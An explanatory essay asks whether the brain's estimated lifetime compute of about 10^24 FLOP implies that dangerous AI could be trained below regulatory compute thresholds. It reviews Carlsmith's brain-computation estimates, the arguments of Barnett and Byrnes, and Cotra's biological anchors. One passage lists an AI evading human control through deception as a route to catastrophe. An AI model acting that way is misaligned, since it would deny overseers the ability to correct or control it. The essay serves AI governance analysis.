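# The human brain's learning efficiency as a bound on the training compute for dangerous AI

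## The argument and the terms it uses

By a common estimate, a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^24 arithmetic operations between birth and adult competence. Developers of the largest AI models use ten to a hundred times as many for training, sometimes more, and much of the regulation that governments have passed or proposed applies only to training on that larger scale. The argument is that if AI methods one day learn as efficiently as people do, someone might be able to train a dangerous AI with too little computation to draw regulators' attention.

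### Operations, speed and efficiency

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. The number of FLOP measures the total work done, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a chip or a brain does it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. If all eight billion people on Earth did one sum every second, without sleep, they would need about four million years to do 10^24 sums.

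Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model, including the stages after pre-training. Many published estimates count only the final run of pre-training, the long stage in which a model learns from a large general dataset, so two figures for the same model can differ. A learner's compute efficiency is how little computation it needs to reach a given ability, and its data efficiency is how little experience or text it needs. Researchers use the term "algorithmic progress" for a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that the term covers better data as well as better algorithms.

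### Why rules attach to computing power

Chips are easier to regulate than data, algorithms or finished models because they are physical objects, while the others can be copied and passed on. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make computing power, or "compute", easier to govern. Large amounts of it are detectable, because they fill data centres and use a lot of electricity. Suppliers can deny it to particular buyers. Officials can measure it. And a few firms dominate the main steps in designing and making the chips. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) likewise lists the amount of compute, its location and its use for training among the things inspectors could verify now or soon.

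AI computing capacity is usually measured against the Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Training runs typically achieve only part of a chip's peak speed. At 40% of peak, a run of 10^26 FLOP occupies about 29,000 H100s for a hundred days. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that each of five leading developers was using the equivalent of between 0.6 and 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing drew 1.9 gigawatts, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at that date, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

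A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or a size of computer cluster, above which a rule applies. A developer can estimate the figure before a training run, a regulator can check it afterwards, and a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using thresholds only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, partly because better algorithms could reduce the compute that an advanced model needs. Sastry and colleagues advise governments to exclude small-scale computing from the controls entirely, partly to protect privacy. They accept that small amounts of compute could also pose major risks, which other kinds of policy will probably have to address. The argument from the brain is about how dangerous the AI systems trained within that exemption could be.

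The question looked remote until December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). A day later backslashN, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, called this really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. If a stronger model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and new methods cut the compute needed to a third, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to reproduce it. Nesov's figures for the model are guesses, but the dispute turns on how much compute dangerous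 abilities require, and the brain is one of the few sources of evidence about how low that amount could be.

### The argument step by step

1. A human brain runs at the equivalent of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, and a person needs twenty to thirty years, or 600 to 950 million seconds, to reach adult competence. The product is a *lifetime compute* of about 10^24 FLOP. This step depends on whether anyone can express the work of neurons in FLOP, and on whether one lifetime is the whole bill, since evolution had shaped the brain before the child was born.

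2. AI developers could find algorithms with the same compute efficiency. To judge this, one has to know how far present training stands from human learning and how fast training is becoming cheaper.

3. A run of 10^24 FLOP fits on modest hardware. A thousand H100s at 40% of peak speed would finish it in 29 days. Whether a real project could manage with so little, once it has also paid for experiments and failed attempts, is a question about engineering and money.

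4. That hardware, and that total, lie below the compute thresholds. Here the test is the text of the laws and draft treaties, which differ a good deal in where they draw the line.

5. So the run goes unseen. This follows only if the authorities have no other way to notice it, before, during or after the training. It also matters less if large developers build comparable systems first and the world has time to prepare.

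The run in step 3 would occupy a thousand chips for a month. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, so the run would use one chip in 16,000.

A shortfall in compute efficiency undermines step 3 well before step 4, at least where the threshold is high. If engineers reach only a fiftieth of the brain's efficiency, their training run takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still under a threshold of 10^26. But to finish it in a month, they need nearly 50,000 H100s, which is no longer modest hardware and would be hard to hide.

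### Barnett and Byrnes

Matthew Barnett made the argument in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), an essay against campaigning for an open-ended halt to AI development. Using the median estimate of the brain's computation from a report by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith, Barnett concluded that it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, and put the price of that much computation at the time "on the order of $1 million". The run would take about 700,000 H100-hours at 40% of peak speed, so the figure implies a price near $1.40 per chip-hour. Barnett argued that such a system, once trained, would be cheap to copy and might run on consumer devices, since the brain weighs 1.4 kilograms and uses 12 watts. Barnett concluded that a lasting halt would require very intrusive surveillance.

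The million dollars covers only the computation. It excludes the research needed to find the algorithm, and Barnett's word "eventually" leaves open how many years that research would take.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) asked mainly what it would take to *run* a trained human-level system. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with broad human-level ability.) Byrnes used a high standard, the scientific inventiveness of the mathematician John von Neumann, and judged 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper limit on the speed required. The Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, delivers 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one gaming computer with this card would be enough to run such a system at human speed.

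In a side note on training, Byrnes observed that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about twenty times the computation of one year of that engineer's work. For AI, he cited an estimate by the analyst Holden Karnofsky that training might take several hundred million times as much computation as the corresponding period of use. If the human ratio holds for future AI, and if a gaming computer can run the system, then people could also train it from scratch on "abundant and untraceable hardware". Training that takes one gaming computer twenty years would take 240 of them a month, provided that the work divides cleanly among them. At 10^14 FLOP/s, twenty years of training comes to about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly one-sixteenth of Barnett's total.

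The estimate depends on both "ifs", and a footnote adds that it describes the technology three years after the method has become widely known, so it is a claim about a mature algorithm. Byrnes's main doubt was that researchers might miss some principle that lets the brain run on little computation, and make up for it with brute force. Byrnes also doubted that the training ratio mattered much for policy. Even if only a few closely watched companies could train such a system, copies of the finished model would leak sooner or later, and adapting a leaked model takes far less computation than training a new one.

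Byrnes (2025) made a bolder claim two years later in *Foom & Doom 1*, guessing that about one gaming card would be enough to train a superhuman system as well as run it, and that tens of thousands of actors would then be able to train one. On the 2023 figures, training on one card would take two decades, so the newer guess presumably relies on Byrnes's belief that 10^14 FLOP/s is an overestimate. It also relies on an algorithm that nobody has found. Byrnes expects this algorithm to be fundamentally different from large language models, and thinks that scaling and refining those models will never make them superhuman. Barnett's argument requires only that existing trends in the cost of chips and the efficiency of algorithms continue, so someone who rejects Byrnes's view of language models can still accept it.

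### What kind of bound the brain provides

It is easy to hear "the brain needs 10^24 FLOP" as a minimum, as though AI could not become that capable for less. The logic runs the other way. Let C* stand for the training compute that the best possible algorithm would need to reach adult human competence. The brain is a working example of a learner that gets there for about 10^24 FLOP, so

C* ≤ 10^24 FLOP,

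as long as the estimate is right and a lifetime is a fair measure of the cost. This is a ceiling on the *least* compute that could suffice. Any particular algorithm, including every one now in use, may need far more.

How far C* might lie below the ceiling is a matter of opinion. Evolution did not design the brain to write software or to be cheap to manufacture, and the brain uses some of its capacity for things like smell. Machines already do some tasks with far fewer resources than biology uses. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's remark that superhuman chess takes a "brain" much smaller than an insect's. As a rough check, Byrnes compares a chess network, which has perhaps 50 million adjustable parameters, with a honey bee, which has about a billion synapses. But chess is narrow, and science may make better use of a brain than chess does. Byrnes guesses that the brain wastes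 a factor of two or so on irrelevant processing, and is less certain how well silicon suits the brain's way of working.

The inequality also doesn't imply that engineers will reach 10^24. Byrnes describes a school of thought which holds that evolution packed the brain with finely tuned machinery, somewhat like a learning algorithm that has already trained on millions of lifetimes, and that programmers will struggle for a long time to match it. Byrnes mostly rejects this view because a small team could work out the necessary details by trial and error, but concedes that nobody knows how the human cortex works, after decades of effort and billions of dollars. The brain's existence doesn't establish when engineers will match it. In 2025, Byrnes tentatively forecast that AGI was "probably 5–25 years" away.

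The bound covers exceptional people as well as average ones. Von Neumann's brain presumably used about as much computation as anyone else's, so the bound for an AI as capable as he was is also near 10^24 FLOP. But his was one brain among billions, and a developer who did not know what made it special might have to pay for many training runs before one produced an AI that capable.

### Dangerous AI and human-level AI

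The argument is about dangerous AI, but the figure it takes from the brain is for human-level AI. A dangerous AI here is a system that gives a small group, or the system itself, a realistic means of causing mass casualties or comparable damage. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, listed the main routes to such harm: making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons much easier for non-experts to obtain, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A human-level AI is one that can do nearly all the intellectual work of a competent adult. Barnett also requires that it cost less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent thought.

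A system can be dangerous while falling far short of human level. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules. When its users had it search for toxic molecules instead, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons agents and new compounds that it predicted to be at least as deadly. Specialised scientific models like this can take very little compute to train, and may need far less than a lifetime's 10^24 FLOP.

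One human-level system, like one additional office worker, would not obviously cause a catastrophe. Byrnes chose the von Neumann standard because one or a few systems of that ability could probably arrange the release of a new pandemic disease. Systems of more ordinary ability would need more copies to do comparable harm. Copying a system costs almost nothing, but running the copies takes hardware. If each copy needs 10^15 FLOP/s, the thousand H100s that trained the system in a month could run about 400 copies at human speed.

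## How the figure of 10^24 operations is reached

The figure of 10^24 operations is the brain's estimated computing speed multiplied by the time it takes to grow up. People roughly agree on the time, so nearly all the uncertainty is in the speed, meaning the number of FLOP/s a computer would need to do what a brain does. Barnett and Byrnes both started from Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and tried four ways of estimating the speed. He warned that the experts were not a representative sample, and that the way he found them probably favoured people sympathetic to low figures.

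Carlsmith estimated how many floating-point operations per second would be enough for a computer to perform any mental task a person can, given the right software. He took this approach because neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, so the brain's speed can't be measured directly in those units. In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he compared the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge in the area is steel. A builder can work out how many bricks would be enough to do the steel's job, but it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "equals". He also assumed that the computer has enough memory, and moves data fast enough, to keep its arithmetic units busy.

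### Counting spikes

A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, down a branching fibre. The branches end at synapses, junctions where a spike can release chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith's "mechanistic method", to which he gave the most weight, estimates how much arithmetic it would take to model this signalling. He reasoned that processes inside a cell affect mental performance only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out the rest of the chemistry.

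The calculation has two steps:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second

10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second × 1 to 100 FLOP each = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

Anatomists can count synapses in samples of tissue, and physiologists can record how often neurons fire, though only for a small share of the brain at once. The number of FLOPs per spike, however, rests on a judgement about how much detail matters. One FLOP is enough for the simplest models, in which a spike adds a fixed amount to the next neuron's running total. The other two orders of magnitude allow for complications that those models leave out.

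A simulation must also work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which again gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives figures that help place specific models in this range. The "leaky integrate-and-fire" model, one of the simplest in use, takes 4 to 40 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or 4 × 10^14 to 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s for a whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, can take more than a thousand FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s for a whole brain. Carlsmith expected many computational neuroscientists to consider that much detail unnecessary.

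The lifetime figure must also cover learning, because the brain learns as it runs. Carlsmith assumed that the operations needed for learning fall within the same range, partly because many of the changes that store memories are slower than spikes. Some, but not all, of the experts he asked were sympathetic. He made a similar assumption about the brain's other forms of signalling, such as slow-acting chemicals, cells other than neurons and local electric fields. These may well matter to thought, but they are slower, less precise or less common than spikes, so he expected them to add few operations to the total.

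The range could be wrong in either direction. Some researchers have trained deep neural networks to imitate a single neuron in detail, and based on one such model, a whole brain might need 10^21 FLOP/s. The true figure could also be lower, because neurons are noisy and often redundant, so modelling every one may be unnecessary. The brain also evolved within tight limits on energy, space and genome size. Carlsmith found the reasons for a lower figure more persuasive. He added that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computation is enough than that it is necessary.

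### Comparing parts of the brain with machines

Another approach is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scale up the computer's operations to the whole brain. Carlsmith tried this with the retina, the thin layer of neural tissue at the back of the eye, and with the visual cortex.

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's work with 10^9 calculations per second, assuming that the retina's job is to detect edges and motion. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's estimate therefore implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain. But the retina also does other things, such as anticipating where a moving object is going. Later neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately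 use roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The two retina estimates differ by a factor of at least ten thousand, and Carlsmith gave them little weight.

For the visual cortex, Carlsmith started with EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. He then guessed how much more computation the classifier would need to become as good as a person, and what share of the brain's capacity a person uses for the same task. In his middle case, the classifier needs a hundred times more computation, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and the task uses between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the brain's capacity. Dividing the computation by the share gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. His low and high guesses give a range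 from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. He called these guesses "very made-up", and took the result only as weak evidence that the range from counting spikes is not much too low.

### Limits from energy and communication

The third method uses Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for an ideal computer to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each FLOP erased one bit, that would be the maximum number of FLOP/s. The maximum falls to about 10^21 if each FLOP erases eight bits, and to about 10^19 for the multiplying circuits in present chips.

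This doesn't strictly prove that 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s would be enough to match a brain. The brain may not work through steps that resemble FLOP, and in theory a machine can do very complicated computations while erasing hardly any bits. Carlsmith still thought it unlikely that a computer would need more than the limit. Several of the experts were confident that the brain uses far more energy per useful step than the physical minimum. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes gives the example of a long nerve fibre, which spends energy along its whole length just to move one bit, without computing anything.

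Carlsmith only briefly discussed the fourth method, which is based on how much information the brain can move around. Paul Christiano, then an adviser to the foundation, judged that the brain's capacity for internal communication was no better than that of a V100, an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. If computing capacity matches communication capacity, the brain may need no more than 10^14 FLOP/s. The research group AI Impacts got a much higher answer from the same idea. It estimated that 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 spikes pass through synapses per second and treated each one as a step along a link in a network, a task on which supercomputers have standard scores. Eight leading supercomputers each performed 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every such step per second, which puts the brain at 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That ratio reflects how engineers design supercomputers, and there is no particular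 reason to expect the brain to share it.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and put the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. These estimates allow a substantial chance, perhaps close to one in two, that the true requirement lies between the two figures. People who quote 10^15 as "the speed of the brain" usually omit this uncertainty.

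### From a speed to a lifetime

Twenty years is 6.3 × 10^8 seconds, and thirty years is 9.5 × 10^8. Multiplying by the speeds in dispute gives the lifetime compute:

| Speed of the brain (FLOP/s) | Total over 20 years (FLOP) | Total over 30 years (FLOP) | Rounded (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 6.3 × 10^21 | 9.5 × 10^21 | 10^22 |
| 10^14 | 6.3 × 10^22 | 9.5 × 10^22 | 10^23 |
| 10^15 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 9.5 × 10^23 | 10^24 |
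| 10^17 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^25 | 10^26 |

Carlsmith did not do this multiplication in his report, which covers the computation needed to run a brain-like system but not to create one. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used the lifetime total as one of several benchmarks in a forecast of the computation needed to train AI.

The inputs contribute very unequally to the spread:

| Input | Low value | High value | Effect on the total |
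|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 | 10-fold |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 | 1 | 10-fold |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 | 100-fold |
| Years of learning | 20 | 30 | 1.5-fold |

The number of FLOP per spike accounts for two of the four orders of magnitude in the range, and it is also the input that depends most on judgement. Using a thirty-year-old instead of a twenty-year-old hardly changes the result. If each of the first three inputs takes the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (about 3 × 10^14 synapses, 0.3 spikes per second and 10 FLOP per spike), the speed is about 10^15 FLOP/s. The speed reaches the top or bottom of its range only if all three inputs do too.

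### The case for 10^14 or less

Byrnes accepts the mechanistic method but argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that Carlsmith was too cautious at every step. He prefers 10^14 synapses. He says the higher count of 10^15 seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram and a calculation that rounded several numbers up and gave every neuron as many synapses as the well-connected pyramidal cells of the cortex. He also thinks 0.1 spikes per second is a better guess than 1. He cites a model in which clusters of synapses on a neuron's branches combine signals with simple AND and OR logic, which a chip could do with much less than one FLOP per spike. With 10^14 synapses, 0.1 spikes per second and 1 FLOP per spike, the total is 10^13 FLOP/s.

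Byrnes then reduces the estimate by perhaps another factor of 100, though he admits that he offers no justification for that number. He argues that counting spikes measures the work needed to simulate the brain's circuits, and that a programmer who understood what the circuits were for could write the same algorithm in a form that suits a chip. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly with thousands of times less work than it would need to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. This further reduction is why he thinks his limit of 10^14 FLOP/s is generous.

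In December 2025 Byrnes added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, released in 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to reproduce its behaviour perfectly struggled to do so in real time on a 3-gigahertz computer, which was a thousand times faster. But in the 1990s people played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs, using emulators that imitated the console loosely and patched whatever went wrong.

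The example shows how much computation an exact copy can require, and that a looser copy requires understanding the original. The people who wrote the loose emulators could see on the screen whether a game was working, and they knew which details they could ignore. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the cortex. Byrnes's reduction might be right given a mature science of the brain, but nobody may be able to achieve it for decades.

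### The case for 10^17

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brain-like AI, criticised a draft of Byrnes's essay, and a long reply beneath the published version continues the same line of argument. According to the reply, about 10^14 spikes do pass through the brain's synapses per second, but a graphics chip rated at 10^14 FLOP/s couldn't handle them. Such chips reach their rated speed only when they multiply large, full grids of numbers. Most of the possible connections between neurons don't exist, so a programmer who lays out the brain's wiring as a grid must fill the gaps with zeros, which turns 10^14 synapses into at least 10^15 entries. Updating them a hundred times a second takes 10^17 FLOP/s, and most of those operations are multiplications by zero.

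Two other critics reached estimates close to that figure. An engineer who designs AI chips multiplied 68 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 1,000 updates a second, and got 6.8 × 10^16 operations per second. David Dalrymple, one of the experts Carlsmith had consulted, proposed 1,000 FLOP per second for each synapse, which gives 10^17 FLOP per second for 10^14 synapses.

The engineer counts fewer synapses than Byrnes but reaches a higher total because he assumes that every synapse is updated a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike arrives. At Carlsmith's firing rates, almost all of those updates would be unnecessary. Programs can avoid them by computing only when a spike occurs. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this "event-driven" approach cuts the computation for a simulated brain by a couple of orders of magnitude or more, which would remove most of the difference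 between the two totals. But they add that the savings shrink in densely connected networks with many spikes, and that software for graphics chips mostly lacks the necessary functions.

A large simulation from 2026 illustrates how poorly sparse circuits fit ordinary computers. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Those nodes have a combined peak speed of about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, but the simulation sustained 2.4 × 10^16, or 1.1% of the peak. The sustained speed is how fast the machine ran this particular model, not an estimate of the brain's own speed. It was low partly because spikes travel between processors in messages averaging 357 bytes, while the network reaches full speed only with packets of several kilobytes. Feng and colleagues had designed their software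 specifically to reduce such losses.

Sparse wiring can therefore greatly increase the hardware needed for a brain-like training run in two ways. If the program skips the zeros, the total stays at 10^24 FLOP, but the chips work far below the usual 40% of their peak. At 1.1% of peak, a thousand H100s would need almost three years for a run that would otherwise take 29 days. If the program multiplies the zeros, the chips stay busy and the total rises towards 10^26 FLOP. A run is more likely to exceed a legal limit on operations only in the second case.

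Byrnes replied to the critics that nobody has to copy the brain's wiring. The brain may represent an idea by the activity of a scattered group of neurons, but a programmer could give the idea a serial number. A hundred neurons that work as a unit could become one function in the code. The reply in Cannell's vein partly concedes the point. According to that reply, large language models are a dense, compact version of what the brain's language areas do, and such a model uses roughly as many FLOP as those areas while it runs, although it needed far more text to learn from. For language at least, engineers have found a design that suits their chips without needing a thousand times as much arithmetic.

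So 10^17 is best understood as the computation needed to copy the brain's circuits onto unsuitable hardware. It is a reasonable estimate for anyone who plans to build a brain-like system by imitation, but weak evidence that the brain's abilities require that much arithmetic. Byrnes's 10^14 has the opposite weakness, since it assumes an understanding that engineers don't yet have. Carlsmith's 10^15 lies between the two and needs neither assumption.

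### Evidence since 2020

Recent measurements favour the lower part of the range for synapses. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics*, published in 2025, found 0.41 synapses per cubic micrometre in the human medial entorhinal cortex, a region near the hippocampus, and cites 0.49 for another part of the cortex. At a density of 0.41 throughout, an average human brain of about 1,200 cubic centimetres, or 1.2 × 10^15 cubic micrometres, would hold about 5 × 10^14 synapses. The true number should be smaller, because much of that volume is white matter, which has few synapses. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, a simulation study from 2024, assumes a higher density of 0.66, which would give 8 × 10^14 if it held throughout the brain. These samples come from a few areas of the cortex and leave out the cerebellum, which contains most of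 the brain's neurons, but a count of 10^15 now looks too high. Lowering the maximum to 5 × 10^14 would halve the top of Carlsmith's range, which is a small change because the range spans a factor of 10,000.

Some recent estimates are far higher, but they aren't based on new measurements of how often neurons fire. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) reaches 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s by allowing 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per firing for each of 86 billion neurons and assuming that they all fire at the physical maximum of 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. Real neurons fire far less often on average. With Carlsmith's firing rates, the same formula gives about 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

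Other papers still build on Carlsmith's estimate. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts his 10^15 FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) prefers 10^16, within a range of 10^15 to 10^17, and attributes the spread to the lack of a standard answer to what counts as computation in a brain. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from 10^15 but raises it by one to two orders of magnitude, to about 3 × 10^16, to allow for AI systems being less efficient than the brain. That adjustment does not belong in the lifetime figure, which describes the brain itself. Including it and then also assuming that engineers will fall short of the brain's efficiency would count the same shortfall twice.

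None of these works measures the computation needed per spike, which is the input that matters most. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the hardware needed to emulate a brain as "radically uncertain" and cite a 2008 study whose estimates ran from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, depending on how much biological detail a faithful copy would need. Their own example calculations leave out the lasting changes at synapses that form new memories, so they are of little use for estimating the computation needed to emulate a brain that learns.

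On this evidence, the best central estimate of lifetime compute is still 10^24 FLOP, with a range from 10^22 to 10^26. Values near the middle are more plausible than values near the ends. A thousand H100s at 40% of peak speed could finish a training run of 10^22 FLOP in seven hours. They would need eight years for 10^26 FLOP, and that run would be as large as those that much of the existing regulation targets. Carlsmith gives a chance of up to 10% that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s, which would put lifetime compute above this range. A lifetime at 10^21 FLOP/s would take nearly 10^30 FLOP. That would occupy all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025 for about five years, and no one could hide a project of that size.

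## What a single lifetime leaves out

The 10^24 FLOP figure covers one brain's computation from birth to adulthood. But evolution shaped that brain over hundreds of millions of years, and the child grew up among people who could already talk, read and do arithmetic. If an AI developer had to use compute to reproduce all that as well, the training run might be too large for all the chips in the world, let alone a thousand.

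### Two opposite answers

Ajeya Cotra tried both ways of counting in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). "TAI" is transformative AI, which Scott Alexander describes in *Biological Anchors* (2022) as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. An anchor is a biological quantity used as a first guess at the compute needed to train transformative AI.

The lifetime anchor is the familiar 10^24 FLOP, counted here over about 32 years. The evolution anchor adds up the work of every animal brain since neurons first appeared:

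10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals alive at a time × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra assumed that the typical animal over this period was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm with several thousand synapses. The resulting estimate is 10^17 times the lifetime figure. All the AI chips operating at the end of 2025, running at 40% of peak speed, would need about 500 billion years to do that much computation.

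She had spent less time on the evolution anchor than on any other, and it could be too high or too low. It could be too high because food and space determined how many animals lived at once, and luck often determined which of them survived, so a deliberate search could probably manage with far fewer. It could be too low because the total covers only the animals' brains, and repeating the process on a computer would also require simulating the world they lived in. Intelligence may also have evolved only by luck, since no one would be around to notice the planets where it didn't.

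Cotra also adjusted the lifetime figure. She multiplied it by 1,000, a factor she chose "somewhat arbitrarily", mainly because the AI systems of 2020 needed far more experience than people do. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had trained on 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often single words), which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had practised for about 10,000 lifetimes. Multiplying by 1,000 raised the median to 10^27 FLOP. She then removed the lowest estimates, because AlphaStar had taken about 10^23 FLOP, and if so little were enough for transformative AI, some company would presumably have built it already. This raised the median to 10^28 FLOP.

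Her other four anchors lie between the two extremes. Three of them assume an artificial network that runs at about ten times the brain's speed and needs as much training as the networks of 2020 did. They differ in the "horizon", which is how long the network acts before it gets feedback on its performance.

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
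| Network, horizon of about half a minute | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Network, horizon of about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Network, horizon of about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor | none given | 10% |

Cotra's 5% weight on the lifetime anchor applies to the methods of 2020, plus whatever researchers could add in two to five years of trying. She expected the compute requirement to fall as methods improved, and allowed that it might one day drop below 10^23. Her 5% is therefore not an estimate of the probability of Barnett's claim that AI would "eventually" learn as efficiently as people.

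In 2021, Byrnes considered the lifetime anchor under the assumptions that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm very different from today's neural networks, that people can understand it, and that someone will eventually work it out. He said he didn't exactly believe these assumptions, but he thought that if they held, most of the reasons for the factor of 1,000 would disappear. The amount of text GPT-3 needed would not indicate how much data an algorithm that learns like a brain would need. It also wouldn't matter that no company had built such a system, because nobody had found the algorithm yet.

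Cotra also argued by analogy with manufacturing, where human products tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to make than their natural counterparts. Byrnes replied that this counted human inefficiency twice, because converting synapses into FLOP already includes a large penalty. By his rough figures, a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s would draw 200 kilowatts to do what the brain does on 20 watts.

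He guessed that a mature version of the algorithm would need much less than a lifetime's compute, since programmers who understood the brain's circuits wouldn't have to simulate them. On his assumptions, he put the chance of training costing less than $10 million at more than 25%. These estimates depend mostly on the assumption that someone finds the algorithm, as evolution already did for the brain.

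### What evolution put into the newborn brain

A brain learns by changing its synapses, and the rules for changing them are present at birth. So are the brain's rough layout and drives such as hunger and curiosity, which make some outcomes rewarding and direct the child's attention. Cotra suggests that babies may also start with some idea of what a face looks like, a feel for the structure of language, an expectation that objects have edges, and some intuitive physics.

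Developers could probably build in an interest in faces easily, but a good learning rule may be much harder to find. To compare two rules, a researcher has to train a learner with each one for long enough to see how it turns out, and for some abilities each test might require years of experience. If the search took a million trials, and each lasted as long as a human upbringing and used 10^24 FLOP, it would take 10^30 FLOP in total. The genome anchor, the evolution anchor and the network with a one-year horizon all assume that developers will have to do a search of this kind, for example to find the ability to learn new skills quickly.

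On this view, a child needs little experience because its ancestors' successes and failures had already selected a brain that makes good use of it. An estimate of training compute that counts only childhood therefore leaves out most of the total.

### How much a small genome proves

Barnett and Byrnes reply that evolution can't have put very much into the brain, because the genome holds so little information. The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 base pairs. Each is one of four chemical letters, so it holds two bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. Even if all of that concerned the brain, and the brain had only 10^14 synapses, which is a low estimate, there would be one bit for every 17,000 synapses. The genome therefore can't list the brain's connections one by one and can hold only general rules for growing and adjusting them.

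Barnett adds that only part of the genome concerns the brain, and that a still smaller part differs between humans and chimpanzees. If 1% of the letters differ, that is 7.5 megabytes for the whole body. Byrnes points out that people invented farming, science and rockets with this one brain design, unchanged, though it had not evolved for any of them.

The essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes a brain that would fit these limits. In this account, the brain learns all significant mental skills, and the only inborn parts are the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits. The rival view is that the genome also encodes many specialised skills.

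The genome argument works well against the idea that a newborn carries a vast store of knowledge, but much less well against the idea that the learning rule took many attempts to find. A small genome limits how much information evolution could store, not how many attempts it took to find that information. A 128-bit encryption key fits into 16 bytes, yet finding it by trying every possible key could take 3 × 10^38 attempts.

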